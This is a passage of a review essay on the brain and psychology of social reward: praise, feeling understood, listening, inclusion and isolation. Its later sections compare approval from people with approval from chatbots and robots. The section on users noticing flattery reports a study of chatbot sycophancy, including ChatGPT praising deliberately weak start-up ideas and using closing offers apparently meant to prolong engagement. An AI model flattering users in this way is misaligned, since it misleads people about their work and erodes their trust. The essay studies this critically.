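
Bayes' theorem shows what the inference depends on:

P(pleasure | activity) = P(activity | pleasure) × P(pleasure) ÷ P(activity)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ventral striatum becomes active in 80% of experiments in which people feel pleasure and in 40% of those in which they don't. If there are 100 experiments of each kind, 120 of the 200 will show activity, and people will have felt pleasure in 80 of those 120. Seeing the activity therefore raises the probability of pleasure from 50% to 67%. If the region were active in 80% of both kinds of experiment, seeing the activity would leave the probability at 50%.

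Some cells in the striatum respond to movement and not to reward, so activity there during praise is only some evidence of pleasure. The evidence is much stronger when volunteers also say they enjoyed the praise.

The popular claim that a compliment gives people "a dopamine hit" relies on two inferences of this kind, one from the fMRI signal to dopamine and another from dopamine to pleasure. Work combining fMRI with PET gives the first inference some support for money, but the result may not carry over to praise. Berridge and Robinson's evidence that liking can occur without dopamine counts against the second. The claim may be half right, if praise releases dopamine and the dopamine makes people want more praise. A scan of someone reading a compliment doesn't establish that it caused either dopamine release or pleasure.

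PET studies of being liked have looked at opioids, the brain's own morphine-like chemicals. *Naltrexone alters responses to social and physical warmth* (Inagaki, Hazlett and Andreescu, 2019) cites one in which people learned that a stranger of the opposite sex liked them. The opioid response in their left ventral striatum was associated with a greater desire for social contact. On that evidence, "an opioid hit" would be at least as good a description of being liked as "a dopamine hit".

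### Blocking the chemistry

In drug experiments, researchers block a chemical messenger and see whether the response to a social reward changes. If it does, the messenger helps produce that response. This evidence doesn't depend on overlap between brain regions.

Inagaki and colleagues gave 80 people either a placebo or naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors. Each volunteer's friends and family had written messages for the study, such as "You light up my entire world." About an hour after taking the pill, the volunteers read these messages in a brain scanner, along with messages from a previous participant's friends and family.

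Messages from the volunteers' own friends and family produced more activity in the ventral striatum and the middle insula, which the researchers analysed together. Naltrexone reduced this difference on both sides of the brain (p = 0.034 on the left and 0.016 on the right). These tests were also one-tailed, and only the result on the right would be significant in a two-tailed test. In the placebo group, people who felt more connected to the writers tended to show a stronger brain response (r = 0.33 on the left and 0.29 on the right), but this link was absent in the naltrexone group.

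However, people on naltrexone did not report feeling significantly less connected. Inagaki and colleagues suggest that such messages are rare and moving enough for the feeling to persist despite a single dose. Even if they are right, the drug changed a brain signal without clearly changing the experience the signal is supposed to reflect, which is a good reason not to treat the signal as a measure of the experience.

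The volunteers also held a warm pack and a cool one. On placebo, the warm pack produced more activity in the same regions than the cool one, and naltrexone removed the difference. So the opioid contribution isn't limited to social rewards, which fits the idea of shared chemistry. Woo and colleagues note that the same drugs affect physical pain and rejection, but caution that chemicals that act widely in the brain can influence two experiences that it represents separately. The naltrexone study also had no money task, so it can't show that the drug affects responses to affection and money alike.

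Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*, directly compared a social reward with a material one. They gave 131 people naltrexone, a placebo, or amisulpride, which blocks some dopamine receptors. The volunteers squeezed a handle to improve their chances of either chocolate-flavoured milk or a gentle stroke on the forearm from an experimenter of the same sex.

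| Average effort (100 = strongest grip) | Placebo | Amisulpride | Naltrexone |
|---|---|---|---|
| For milk | 80 | 75 | 74 |
| For touch | 76 | 78 | 74 |

Both drugs reduced the effort people made for milk, but neither clearly reduced the effort they made for touch. Taken at face value, this counts against a shared mechanism, but the volunteers' faces reacted more strongly to milk from the start, which left more for a drug to reduce. Korb and colleagues also say that their study could have missed small effects. The dose of amisulpride, the drug used to block dopamine, was near the bottom of the range that does so, and smaller doses can increase dopamine signalling.

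Neither drug changed how much people said they wanted or liked either reward. On naltrexone, people smiled less at the rewards they liked most, though this result was not significant after correction for multiple tests. There was no sign that the effect differed between milk and touch.

*Effects of dopamine and opioid receptor antagonism on the neural processing of social and nonsocial rewards*, a brain-imaging study with the same two kinds of reward, gives more support to the idea of shared chemistry. Blocking opioid receptors reduced activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex when people received the food and the touch they valued most. Blocking dopamine receptors had no clear effect on activity while people waited for a reward, and neither drug changed behaviour.

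The wider evidence on opioids is mixed. *The Role of Mu-Opioids for Reward and Threat Processing in Humans*, a review, reports that blocking opioids modestly reduces feelings of connection. It also cites at least three studies, including the one by Korb and colleagues, in which people enjoyed caresses as much or more when opioids were blocked.

Animal experiments give stronger evidence that these systems matter for social life, but the behaviour they study is less like receiving approval. Inagaki and colleagues cite work in which animals showed less bonding behaviour when researchers blocked their opioids or removed a receptor gene, though in some experiments the opioid blocker naltrexone increased it. According to Báez-Mendoza and Schultz, the striatum is critical for forming and keeping pair bonds in voles that mate for life. A vole's attachment to its mate may share some chemistry with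 a person's pleasure in a compliment, but evidence about one is not enough to draw conclusions about the other.

### How far the likeness to material rewards goes

Approval can teach people which actions to repeat, as material rewards do, and it activates parts of the striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex that money also activates. In these respects, the evidence supports the common claim that approval works on the brain much as material rewards do. Approval and money may also produce similar patterns of activity in the left caudate nucleus and the nucleus accumbens, though the evidence for this comes from 19 people. Opioids probably contribute to the response to affectionate words, as they do to some physical pleasures.

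Approval can act as a reward without sharing neurons with other rewards. Money and compliments could excite entirely different neurons and still both shape what a person does next. Some stronger claims do require shared neurons, such as the claim that praise is addictive because it acts on the same cells as cocaine. The recordings from rats don't support that claim, since even juice and cocaine mostly excite different cells.

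## Being understood, listened to and included

People also enjoy social contact without praise. Anna might feel better after talking about her brother because her friend listened for an hour or understood what was really bothering her, even if he didn't compliment her. Researchers have studied several of these experiences separately, but a single conversation can provide most of them.

### Feeling understood

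In *The neural bases of feeling understood and not understood*, Morelli, Torre and Eisenberger (2014) asked students to write about the six best and six worst events of their lives that they were willing to discuss. The students then filmed themselves talking about eight of them, such as winning a scholarship or going through a break-up. About a week later, 21 of the students lay in a scanner and watched emotional 20-second clips from their own videos. After each clip, they read three sentences that another student had supposedly chosen in reply. Some replies were understanding ("I understand why that affected you a lot") and others were not ("I don't get why you reacted like that").

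No other student had actually seen the videos, and the researchers had written the replies, but the replies still had a large effect. The researchers averaged a rating of how understood the students felt (1 to 4) with a rating of how good the reply made them feel (1 to 9), so the highest possible score was 6.5. The students averaged 5.42 after understanding replies and 2.04 after the others. They also liked the supposed writers more when they felt understood.

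In the 19 students with usable scans, replies that showed understanding produced more activity in the ventral striatum and the middle insula, an area that earlier studies had linked to closeness with other people. Activity in the ventral striatum also rose with the students' scores. But half of each score was a rating of pleasure, so this correlation doesn't isolate the feeling of being understood. The statistical threshold was also lenient, at p < 0.005 without correction for the number of voxels tested, in clusters of at least 25 voxels.

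The experiment had no neutral reply, such as "I watched your video", so it can't separate the pleasure of being understood from the disappointment of being misunderstood. Some students may have been very disappointed. Those who were more sensitive to rejection had a stronger response to the cold replies in the anterior insula, which researchers associate with unpleasant feelings (r = 0.61). That correlation is probably too high, because the researchers chose the area because its response correlated with rejection sensitivity, then measured the correlation there.

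The wording of the replies is another problem. "I would've reacted the same way" expresses agreement and implies that the writer is similar to the student. *Shared understanding and social connection*, a review, describes decades of research in which people were drawn to others who shared their attitudes. Morelli and colleagues say that their task partly mixes understanding with validation. To separate the two, researchers would need replies like "I can see you felt abandoned, but I think you were unfair to him", which shows understanding without validation. Until someone tests such replies, it remains unknown how much of people's response to sympathetic messages is due to understanding.

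### Talking about oneself and having a listener

People may enjoy talking about themselves regardless of the reply. Tamir's (2014) doctoral dissertation, *A Social Neuroscience Perspective on Egocentric Influence*, reports that people disclose something about themselves in 30 to 40% of conversation. Tamir and Mitchell (2012), in *Disclosing information about the self is intrinsically rewarding*, investigated whether people do this partly because they value it for its own sake.

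In one brain-scanning experiment, 78 people alternated between giving their own opinions and judging someone else's, according to the medical digest NEJM Clinician. In another, 117 people described their own personality or that of the US president. The nucleus accumbens and the ventral tegmental area, which support reward, were more active when people answered about themselves, according to Scientific American's *The Neuroscience of Everybody's Favorite Topic*. *Self disclosure during adolescence* extended this work to 125 girls aged 10 to 13. Disclosure also engaged reward regions in the girls, and some regions involved in emotion and social life responded more when the information was intimate.

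Tamir and Mitchell also measured the value of disclosure in money. As Time's *Why We Talk About Ourselves* explains, people were paid 1 to 4 cents to answer questions, and could choose between questions about themselves, other people and neutral facts. For example, a woman might be offered 3 cents to say whether the president enjoys skiing, or 2 cents to say whether she does. If she answers about herself, she gives up a cent. Overall, people gave up 17% of their earnings in this way. When the payments were equal, they chose to answer about themselves two-thirds of the time.

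These choices are better evidence of reward than a scan alone, because people gave up money to answer questions about themselves. But they never had to give up more than 3 cents on a question, so we can't tell how much they would sacrifice if more money were at stake. Questions about oneself may also take less effort to answer, so some people may have been paying for an easier task.

In a follow-up experiment, each volunteer brought a friend or relative, who waited in the next room. The computer sent some of the volunteer's answers to the companion immediately and kept others private, even from the researchers. Sharing an answer increased activity in the reward system whether the answer was about the volunteer or someone else. Talking about oneself also increased activity, and doing both increased it by about the sum of the two effects. When people could choose between sharing their answers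 and keeping them private, they gave up 25% of their potential earnings to share them, a preference that effort can't explain.

The additive result is the most direct evidence that one conversation can combine several social rewards. But it covers only two of them, and the pleasures may not add up even though the brain signals do.

*Increased frequency of social interaction is associated with enjoyment enhancement* (Kawamichi, Sugawara and colleagues, 2016) lists being actively listened to, along with praise and money, among the rewards that activate the ventral striatum. It draws on a 2015 experiment by Kawamichi and another team, in which volunteers saw people respond to accounts of the volunteers' own experiences, either with or without signs of active listening. The volunteers preferred the active listeners, and they also saw the experiences more positively when an active listener had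 responded to them. Anna might therefore think better of how she handled the quarrel after talking to a good listener, even if nobody had defended her.

### Company without conversation

Companions can make an experience more pleasant without talking or listening. Wagner, Galli and colleagues (2014), in *Beautiful friendship*, tested 30 pairs of close friends, all women. One friend lay in the scanner while the other sat at a laptop in the next room. Both looked at pictures that were pleasant (food, for example), unpleasant (car accidents) or neutral (household objects). Before each picture, a message told them whether they would see it together or the friend at the laptop would do a number task instead.

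The women felt slightly better when they believed they were looking at an emotional picture with their friend. The average improvement was 0.11 points on a 13-point scale, and it was about the same for pleasant and unpleasant pictures. In the 26 women with usable scans, the ventral striatum and part of the orbitofrontal cortex were also more active for shared emotional pictures, but not for shared neutral ones.

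The message was false whenever it said the friend was busy. Both women saw the same pictures in the same order throughout, so only their belief about sharing varied. The effect is therefore unlikely to have come from anything the friend did. But the message also told the women which condition they were in, and a shift this small could come from a general idea that things are nicer with a friend.

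The brain results are harder to explain that way, but they don't fully match the ratings. Women whose ratings improved more did not show a significantly larger increase in reward-system activity. The announcement that a friend would be watching did not increase activity in the ventral striatum, so there was no sign that the women looked forward to the shared pictures. Wagner and colleagues also caution that the effect might disappear or reverse with strangers or opponents.

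Kawamichi and colleagues' 2016 study did use strangers. Volunteers in a scanner played an on-screen ball-tossing game with what they believed were four other people. Researchers usually use this game to study exclusion, by having the other players stop throwing the ball to the volunteer. Here the other players threw to the volunteer more often as the game went on. The volunteer got 6 of every 30 tosses in the early rounds, an equal share among five players, and 13 in the later rounds.

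More tosses also mean more button presses, so the volunteers did a second task in which they pressed a button 6 or 13 times per round with no ball and no players. The researchers then compared the increases:

(13 tosses − 6 tosses) − (13 presses − 6 presses)

Activity in the ventral striatum increased more in the ball game than in the button task. On a scale of 0 to 100, the extra tosses raised enjoyment by about 7 points more than the volunteers said they had expected, compared with about 2 points for the extra presses. However, the volunteers reported their expectations only after the scan, when they already knew how the game had gone.

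The volunteers already had a fair share of the ball at 6 tosses, so the experiment compares being included with being a favourite. They may have responded to popularity or attention as much as to belonging. The experiment also cannot show whether it mattered that the other players seemed to be people. A computer controlled all four, and the analysis excluded six of the 38 volunteers because they suspected this. It also excluded a seventh who gave every round the same top rating. Kawamichi and colleagues cite earlier research on the game in which people who knew the other players were virtual had much the same emotional response as people playing with real ones.

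### Belonging and responsiveness

Wagner's and Kawamichi's teams explain their results by the need to belong, a theory the psychologists Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary set out in 1995. Baumeister and Leary argued that people have a basic drive to form lasting relationships in which others care about them and contact is regular and pleasant. Like hunger, the drive should weaken once a person has enough, and a new relationship should be able to make up for one that has ended. To show how strong the drive is, Kawamichi's team cites a finding that people felt threatened when other players left them out of the ball game, even if being included cost them money.

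The need to belong explains why contact is rewarding in general, but it is less helpful in explaining why Anna would rather talk to one friend than another who is equally fond of her. Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver's 1988 account of intimacy is more useful here because it follows a conversation step by step. One person reveals something that matters to them, and the other responds. If the first person takes the response to mean that the other understands them, respects their point of view and cares about them, they feel closer and are likely to reveal more. Psychologists now call this sense of being understood, respected and cared about "perceived partner responsiveness".

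In diary studies that Morelli and colleagues cite, people felt closer to others and more satisfied with life on days when they felt better understood, which fits this account. These studies can't show what causes what, because someone in a good mood may also find other people more understanding.

Understanding usually comes with caring and respect, but Auger, Thai and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Creating Deeper Relationship Bonds* that it also contributes something of its own. People rely on a mental picture of themselves and the world to make sense of what happens to them. When someone else understands their experience, they take it as a sign that this picture is consistent. Auger and colleagues call the resulting sense that life fits together "coherence". Being misunderstood raises the unpleasant possibility that the picture is wrong. A friend who loves Anna but is baffled by her anger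 gives her affection without this reassurance.

Auger and colleagues tested whether being understood makes a relationship more central to a person's identity. In one study, 261 people read about a woman called Jane. Half read that her partner understood her but was sometimes unsupportive, and half read that he cared for her deeply but sometimes didn't understand her. Readers thought the relationship was more central to Jane's identity when he understood her (4.95 against 4.23 on a seven-point scale), though they thought she was equally satisfied. This mainly shows what people believe about relationships. A study that followed real couples gives better evidence. Feeling understood predicted how central people considered the relationship to their identity, and feeling cared for or accepted didn't reliably improve the prediction.

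The evidence that coherence is the reason is weaker. It comes from an experiment in which people imagined someone close to them understanding them well or badly. The researchers excluded 47 people who said this partner or friend would really have reacted the other way. Excluding people for how they responded to the instructions can make the two groups differ in ways that random assignment is meant to prevent. Auger and colleagues therefore say only that coherence "may be" one mechanism. Their studies also measure how important a relationship is, and a relationship can be important to someone without being enjoyable.

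### Being praised and being known

If people value being seen accurately, they should have mixed feelings about praise they haven't earned. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people prefer to be seen accurately or favorably. William Swann titled a 1990 chapter on this question "To be adored or to be known". According to self-enhancement theory, people want others to think as well of them as possible. Swann's self-verification theory holds that people want others to see them as they see themselves, even when their own view is unflattering. A familiar self-image helps them predict how others will treat them, and feedback that conflicts with it makes the world less predictable.

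Suppose a teacher calls two students' essays brilliant. Marta thinks hers is good, so self-enhancement theory and self-verification theory both predict that she will be pleased. The theories differ on Jonas, who thinks his is poor. Self-enhancement theory predicts that he will enjoy the compliment anyway, perhaps more than Marta does if he is rarely praised. Self-verification theory predicts that he will feel uneasy, doubt the teacher's judgement, and in time prefer a teacher who sees his work as he does.

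Auger and colleagues summarise two findings that favour self-verification. People with a low opinion of themselves were less committed to a spouse who thought highly of them, the opposite of what self-enhancement theory predicts. People were also more attracted to a new acquaintance whose positive feedback seemed accurate than to one whose positive feedback did not. The second result is weaker evidence against self-enhancement because all the feedback was positive, and someone who wants praise could also prefer it to be accurate.

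The theories may describe different responses. Commitment to a spouse reflects years of living together, whereas the brain scans of people reading compliments recorded a few seconds. Jonas could enjoy reading the word "brilliant" and still conclude by evening that the teacher doesn't know him. On this view, unearned praise would be pleasant at first but do little for the relationship, although neither of Auger and colleagues' two examples tests this directly.

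Self-verification is also easy to mistake for a wish to hear the truth. People want confirmation of how they see themselves, and that view may be wrong. Anna thinks of herself as the one who holds her family together. A friend who tells her so praises her and confirms her self-image, so both theories predict that she'll welcome it. Neither theory predicts that she'll welcome hearing that her brother does more for their mother than she realises.

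### Ten hours alone

Baumeister and Leary's comparison with hunger implies that people should want contact more when they have gone without it. Tomova and colleagues (2020) tested this with 40 people in *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger*. Each person spent ten hours in complete social isolation on one day and ten hours without food on another. After each period, the researchers scanned their brains while they looked at pictures of food and of people socialising.

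After isolation, the volunteers felt lonely and craved company. Midbrain areas that contain dopamine cells responded to pictures of food after fasting and to pictures of social contact after isolation, and stronger responses went with stronger reported cravings. But the striatum and cortex responded differently to the two kinds of craving. This fits the mixture of shared and separate mechanisms that researchers have found for approval and money.

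Craving is a form of wanting, so this is good evidence that a day alone makes people want company more. It doesn't establish that they enjoy company more when they get it, because the volunteers saw only pictures. Ten hours of voluntary isolation with a known end is also very different from years of loneliness. Even so, the result is a reason to expect that someone who has spoken to nobody all day will want the same friendly message more. Most experiments on approval don't first deprive people of company, so they could underestimate how strongly isolated people want approval.

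### Whether anyone has to understand

Several of these rewards don't require another person to understand anything. No student watched the videos in Morelli and colleagues' experiment, and nobody threw the ball in Kawamichi and colleagues'. Wagner and colleagues' volunteers responded to a message about their friend that was false half the time. In the short term, the impression of being understood or included is enough. Talking about oneself doesn't require even that impression, since Tamir and Mitchell found that answering questions about oneself activates the reward system even in private.

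But the impression may be hard to keep up for long without some real understanding. "I understand why that affected you a lot" fits a scholarship, a break-up or almost any other story, and the students read only three such sentences at a time. Anna would probably notice if her friend said nothing else for an hour. To keep her feeling understood, he would have to refer correctly to the birthday, the children who heard her, and her tiredness at being the only one who remembers. That takes at least some grasp of what she has told him, which is one reason to ask separately about chatbots that make people feel heard.

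People who feel that nobody understands them may be right. In *Lonely Individuals Process the World in Idiosyncratic Ways*, Baek, Hyon and colleagues (2023) scanned 66 first-year university students and compared how their brains responded to the same material. Lonelier students' responses were less like those of their peers, particularly in regions where similar responses are associated with a shared perspective. This held after the researchers controlled for how isolated the students were and who was friends with whom. Loneliness could cause the difference or result from it. More company might not help lonely students much if the people around them still see things differently.

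Real understanding matters most for what happens after the conversation. Auger and colleagues cite research on older mothers and daughters who look after each other. Each was more satisfied with the care she received when the other knew her better. A carer who only seems to understand may be comforting to talk to but still give the wrong kind of help.

The reassurance that Auger and colleagues describe is also useful only if it comes from real understanding. When Anna's friend says her anger makes sense, she takes it as evidence that she has judged the quarrel correctly. It is evidence only if he followed what happened and would have told her if her anger hadn't made sense. If he would have said the same thing whatever she told him, she may feel just as reassured, but she has learned nothing about whether she was right.

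## Whether approval is rewarding when it is insincere or comes from a machine

In many experiments on approval, including those by Izuma's, Meshi's and Morelli's teams, the researchers made up the feedback. The volunteers' reward systems responded anyway, so a compliment can be rewarding even when no real person has made the judgment. But these volunteers believed that a person had judged them. Someone who reads a chatbot's praise usually knows that no person has, which might make the praise less rewarding.

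Approval might be less rewarding when it is insincere, as well as when it is nobody's opinion, and these two problems can occur separately. A flattering salesman has opinions but hides them. A program that praises only correct answers has no opinions, but its praise is a reliable sign that an answer is correct. Praise from a sycophantic chatbot has both problems, since it is unreliable and nobody's opinion.

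### Praise that comes regardless

*Sincere praise and flattery* (Fujiwara, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2023) defines sincere praise as positive feedback that depends on how well someone has done, and flattery as positive feedback that doesn't. Flattery can therefore be true, but only by chance. Similarly, Anna's friend would be flattering her if he took her side whatever she told him.

Researchers scanned 31 students who searched a grid of L's for a single T. After each search, one of three coloured faces on the screen gave feedback. The sincere face responded to quick correct answers with "Excellent! Nice" and to slow ones with "Excellent! But slow". The flattering face responded to both with "Excellent! Nice". The third showed a meaningless row of X's. The students had already done 90 practice trials, which gave them time to learn which face was which.

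Although about half of the sincere face's feedback included a criticism, the students said it pleased them more than the flatterer's. They also said the flatterer's feedback pleased them more than the row of X's. The instructions presented the faces as avatars, not people, so this is some evidence that praise from a program can please someone who knows it is insincere, though the praise was only more pleasing than a row of X's.

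In the scans, the right nucleus accumbens responded more to sincere praise than to flattery (p = 0.02 after correction for testing five regions). This fits the idea that flattery is a weaker reward, but neither kind of praise produced significantly more activity there than the X's did. Attention could also explain the difference, because students had a reason to read the sincere face's words, which showed whether they had been quick. The flatterer's words were always the same after a correct answer.

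Students who scored higher on a questionnaire about seeking praise had a weaker preference for the sincere face over the flatterer's (r = −0.42). The sample is small for a correlation of this kind, but the result suggests that some people may discount empty praise less than others.

Flattery can also affect what people do. Fujiwara and colleagues cite a 1997 experiment by B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass in which flattery from a computer made people as willing to do a task as sincere praise did. In one marketing study they cite, flattery lowered customers' trust in the speaker and their willingness to buy, while in another it persuaded people who could tell it was insincere. The results may differ partly because customers know what a salesman wants from them, whereas few people in 1997 would have suspected a computer of having a motive.

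### Users who notice the flattery

People now suspect chatbots, or at least the companies that make them, of having a motive. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. Many users found the flattery irritating. One complained that ChatGPT opened every technical answer by praising the question. Others took its closing offers of further help as an attempt to keep them using it.

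Some users had tested their suspicions. One proposed deliberately weak start-up ideas and found that ChatGPT supported them all. Others gave the same prompt to a rival chatbot and got criticism where ChatGPT had given praise. Many then wrote standing instructions to stop the praise. People who go to this trouble evidently don't find the compliments rewarding, at least once they have noticed the pattern.

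Noticing that approval is insincere does not put everyone off. Noshin and colleagues found that people who were dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming replies on purpose. Tomova found that ten hours alone made people crave company, so people who get little approval elsewhere may want it more and care less where it comes from. They may also want something different from a reply. Praise delays the answer for a developer who asks why his code fails, but someone who has had a terrible day may be writing only to get a kind reply.

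The posts can't show how common either reaction is. The researchers found them by searching for 73 words connected with sycophancy, which favours people who had noticed it and felt strongly enough to write. The search misses users who mistake flattery for an honest opinion, because they have nothing to complain about.

### The same words from a person and from a machine

A friend's reply and a chatbot's can differ in both their wording and what the reader believes about the author, and these differences can have opposite effects. In a hypothetical example, a person's reply scores 6 out of 10 for making someone feel heard. A machine's wording adds 1 point, but knowing that a machine wrote it subtracts 0.7, so the machine's reply scores 6.3, still higher than the person's. If that knowledge subtracted 1.5 points instead, the machine's reply would score 5.5, lower than the person's.

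In 2024 Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak separated the effect of who wrote a message from the effect of who recipients believed wrote it. Messages written by an AI made people feel more heard than messages written by other people, but recipients felt less heard when they believed a message came from an AI.

Other evidence suggests that AI replies are well worded. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, asked 556 people in four experiments to read accounts of personal experiences and compare replies to them. The readers rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those written by people, including trained crisis responders, and knowing who had written each reply did not reverse the result. But the readers were judging replies to someone else's story, and a person can admire a letter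 of condolence without being comforted by it. The ratings are therefore better evidence of the quality of the writing than of its effect on someone in distress.

The cleanest test of how beliefs about the author matter keeps the real author the same and changes only the label. Metzgar's *Thinking Machines or Thinking Minds?* reports preliminary results from a Princeton experiment that did this. Volunteers lay in a scanner and had 40 conversations of two and a half minutes each. They believed that some were with people called Sam and Casey and the rest with ChatGPT or Gemini, but a language model wrote every reply, always with the same instructions to pretend to be human.

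The first 15 volunteers rated the conversations with supposed humans as better (3.04 against 2.82 on average) and felt more connected to those partners (2.72 against 2.40). These gaps are small but consistent enough across volunteers to be clearly significant. All 15 said afterwards that chatbots have no mind. When asked what differences they had noticed, several described ones that the set-up gave no reason to expect. One said of the supposed humans, "I could almost feel where they would take a pause to think."

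The label had no detectable effect on how much the volunteers said, how many questions they asked or how polite they were. With 15 volunteers, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Still, the volunteers seem to have talked to the chatbots much as they talked to the people, and then rated the chatbots lower.

In 2025, Rubin and colleagues studied how people respond to written empathy when it is labelled as coming from a human or an AI. Psychotherapy Networker's *OMG! I'm in Love with a Machine!* describes what appears to be their work. People found replies more caring and meaningful when they were labelled as human, and they preferred a slower human reply to an instant one from an AI. This preference is stronger evidence than a rating because choosing the human reply meant waiting longer.

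*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes this conflict between ratings and choices as a paradox, but it is less puzzling if people want more from empathy than well-chosen words. Anna may value a friend's listening as a sign that she matters to him, because he gave up part of his evening to do it, whereas a chatbot gives up nothing. However, a choice between a person and a machine assumes that a person is available, and for someone awake at three in the morning, the alternative to the chatbot may be no reply.

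### Feeling close to a known chatbot

Even if people discount approval from machines, it could still have some value to them. Alessia Telari and colleagues tested this by varying how a chatbot behaved towards people who knew they were talking to a chatbot. Dolan (2026) describes their two experiments in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*. In one, 163 people in Italy chatted with it by text for eight minutes about anything they liked. The researchers had either instructed the chatbot to be warm and empathetic, instructed it to be factual and unemotional, or left it on its default settings.

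People who talked to the warm version felt closer to it, were more satisfied with the conversation, and reported a greater sense of belonging. The last result matters because it concerns the person's own state, whereas a rating of the chatbot's empathy might only show that people can recognise a warm style.

In the other experiment, the chatbot asked 158 people either small-talk questions or personal ones adapted from an exercise that builds closeness between strangers. Personal questions led people to reveal more, people who revealed more found the chatbot more responsive, and those who found it more responsive felt more connected to it. Reis and Shaver proposed the same sequence for intimacy between people. The researchers randomized the questions and the chatbot's style, but not how responsive each person found it, so the evidence for the later steps is correlational.

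The tone of the replies affected closeness more than the depth of the questions did. Warmth still had an effect when participants knew their partner was a program, at least over eight minutes. Neither experiment included a human partner, so the results don't show how this closeness compares with what people would feel talking to a stranger or a friend.

### Learning and effort

A reward should also change what people do. Sugawara, Tanaka and colleagues (2012), in *Social Rewards Enhance Offline Improvements in Motor Skill*, taught 48 people to tap out a sequence with their fingers and praised some of them straight after training. Those who were praised improved more between practice sessions, while the brain consolidates a new skill. *Two is better than one* extended this work to robots and on-screen characters, and found that praise from two of them helped more than praise from one. It also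 cites earlier studies in which praise from such agents raised motivation and improved performance during a task.

A chatbot's encouragement can help people remember what they study, according to an experiment by Jiaqi Yin and colleagues. *An AI chatbot's feedback style can alter your brain activity during learning* (Petrova, 2025) describes the experiment, in which 93 students learned about the heart and blood vessels from a chatbot. After each of 15 modules, the chatbot encouraged one group ("Great! I believe you will do better in the future learning"), asked a second group to reflect on their understanding, and suggested a break to the third. The encouraged students remembered more facts than those who were only told to take a break.

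But the students who answered questions about their understanding also remembered more facts, without any praise, and they applied what they had learned better than both other groups. The benefit of encouragement may therefore have come from a more engaging conversation. None of these learning studies compared the same praise from a human and a machine, so they can show that a machine's praise has an effect but not how that effect compares with that of a person's praise.

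### Talking to a robot in a scanner

For *Brain activity during reciprocal social interaction investigated using conversational robots* (2019), Rauchbauer, Nazarian and colleagues scanned 21 people during one-minute live conversations with a person and with a robot. Talking to the person produced more activity than talking to the robot in the amygdala and the hypothalamus, which the researchers associate with social motivation, and in the temporoparietal junction, which helps people work out what others are thinking. The researchers had also expected a difference in the medial prefrontal cortex but found none.

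*Speaking with a robot is not as pleasant*, a statement from CNRS, the French research organisation behind the study, adds the basal ganglia to the list of regions and says that talking to humans activates the brain's "social reward system" more than talking to a robot does. This interpretation is reasonable because the basal ganglia include the striatum, which is involved in reward, but the amygdala responds to threats as well as rewards. The statement gives no ratings of how pleasant the conversations were, so its title relies on a reverse inference from brain activity to pleasure. More activity with a person also doesn't mean that the robot produced no reward.

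The robot was also poor at conversation. Chaminade and Spatola (2022), in *Perceived facial happiness during conversation correlates with insular and hypothalamus activity*, report that volunteers saw an artificial head with a projected face and believed it was acting on its own. In fact, the person they talked to in the other conversations operated it from a tablet, choosing stored sentences such as "It is a yellow pear", which it spoke in a synthetic voice. Its facial expressions were mostly random movements.

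Chaminade and Spatola later analysed the same scans and found that activity in parts of the right insula and in the hypothalamus rose with the happiness on the human partner's face, but not on the robot's. *Precuneus brain response changes differently during human–robot and human–human dyadic social interaction* (Spatola and Chaminade, 2022), another analysis of the scans, reports that activity in the posterior cingulate cortex increased over the twelve conversations with the person but did not change significantly over the twelve with the robot. The researchers suggest that participants were forming a bond with their human partner. They also say that the robot's meagre social signals limit what the result can show about other machines. The person could continue a shared joke from one conversation to the next, but the robot had almost no way to do so.

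A current chatbot doesn't have most of these handicaps. It can refer back to what someone has told it, and it doesn't depend on a fixed stock of sentences. If the robot's stilted replies caused the differences in brain activity, a fluent chatbot might produce much smaller ones. But better replies wouldn't reduce the differences if they arose because the volunteers believed they were talking to a machine. The robot experiment changed both the replies and the belief, so it can't separate these explanations.

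There is some evidence that merely believing the other party is a machine affects the brain's response. Chaminade and Spatola cite a study in which the hypothalamus responded less when people believed they were playing a game against a robot, even though they never saw their opponent. In the conversations with the robot, the volunteers discussed pictures of superheroes and rotten fruit for a supposed advertising campaign. Neither the game nor the conversations involved approval, so we can learn little from either about how the brain responds to a machine's praise.

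### Being judged by an AI

Peters, Ohlsen and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Altered neural processing of evaluative feedback from presumed conscious AI*, which recorded electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) while 40 people received personal judgements from a person and from AI systems. Each volunteer first had a filmed conversation with a stranger. The researchers then said that the stranger had rated the volunteer's personality, and that two AI systems had also rated it from a transcript. One was ChatGPT, and the other was an invented system called AICA-2 that was supposedly capable of conscious processing.

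During the recording, the volunteer saw an adjective and then a coloured circle that showed whether the judge's verdict was positive, neutral or negative. All the verdicts were random. The volunteers rated positive verdicts as more pleasant than negative ones, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the judges. The researchers had predicted that good and bad verdicts would matter most when they came from the person. The pleasantness ratings did not support this prediction, though a study of 40 people could have missed a modest difference.

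Volunteers did rate the person's verdicts as more arousing. Those verdicts also produced a larger late positive potential, a brain wave that begins about 0.4 seconds after a stimulus and reflects how closely people evaluate the stimulus and relate it to themselves. The difference was about 0.4 of a standard deviation against ChatGPT and 0.3 against AICA-2.

This extra response was about as large for criticism and neutral verdicts as for praise, so it seems to reflect closer attention to what a person thinks more than extra pleasure in a person's praise. Peters and colleagues also cite findings that people accept criticism more readily from a computer than from another person. Perhaps a machine's opinion matters less to people, so they find its praise less exciting and its criticism less painful.

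The volunteers had met the human judge but had only read about the AI systems, so familiarity could explain part of the difference. It is less likely to be the whole explanation, because in earlier experiments a supposed human sender had a similar effect even when volunteers met nobody. *Emotion in Context* (Schindler, Vormbrock and Kissler, 2019), for instance, compared a supposed human sender with a computer and also varied how predictable the sender was.

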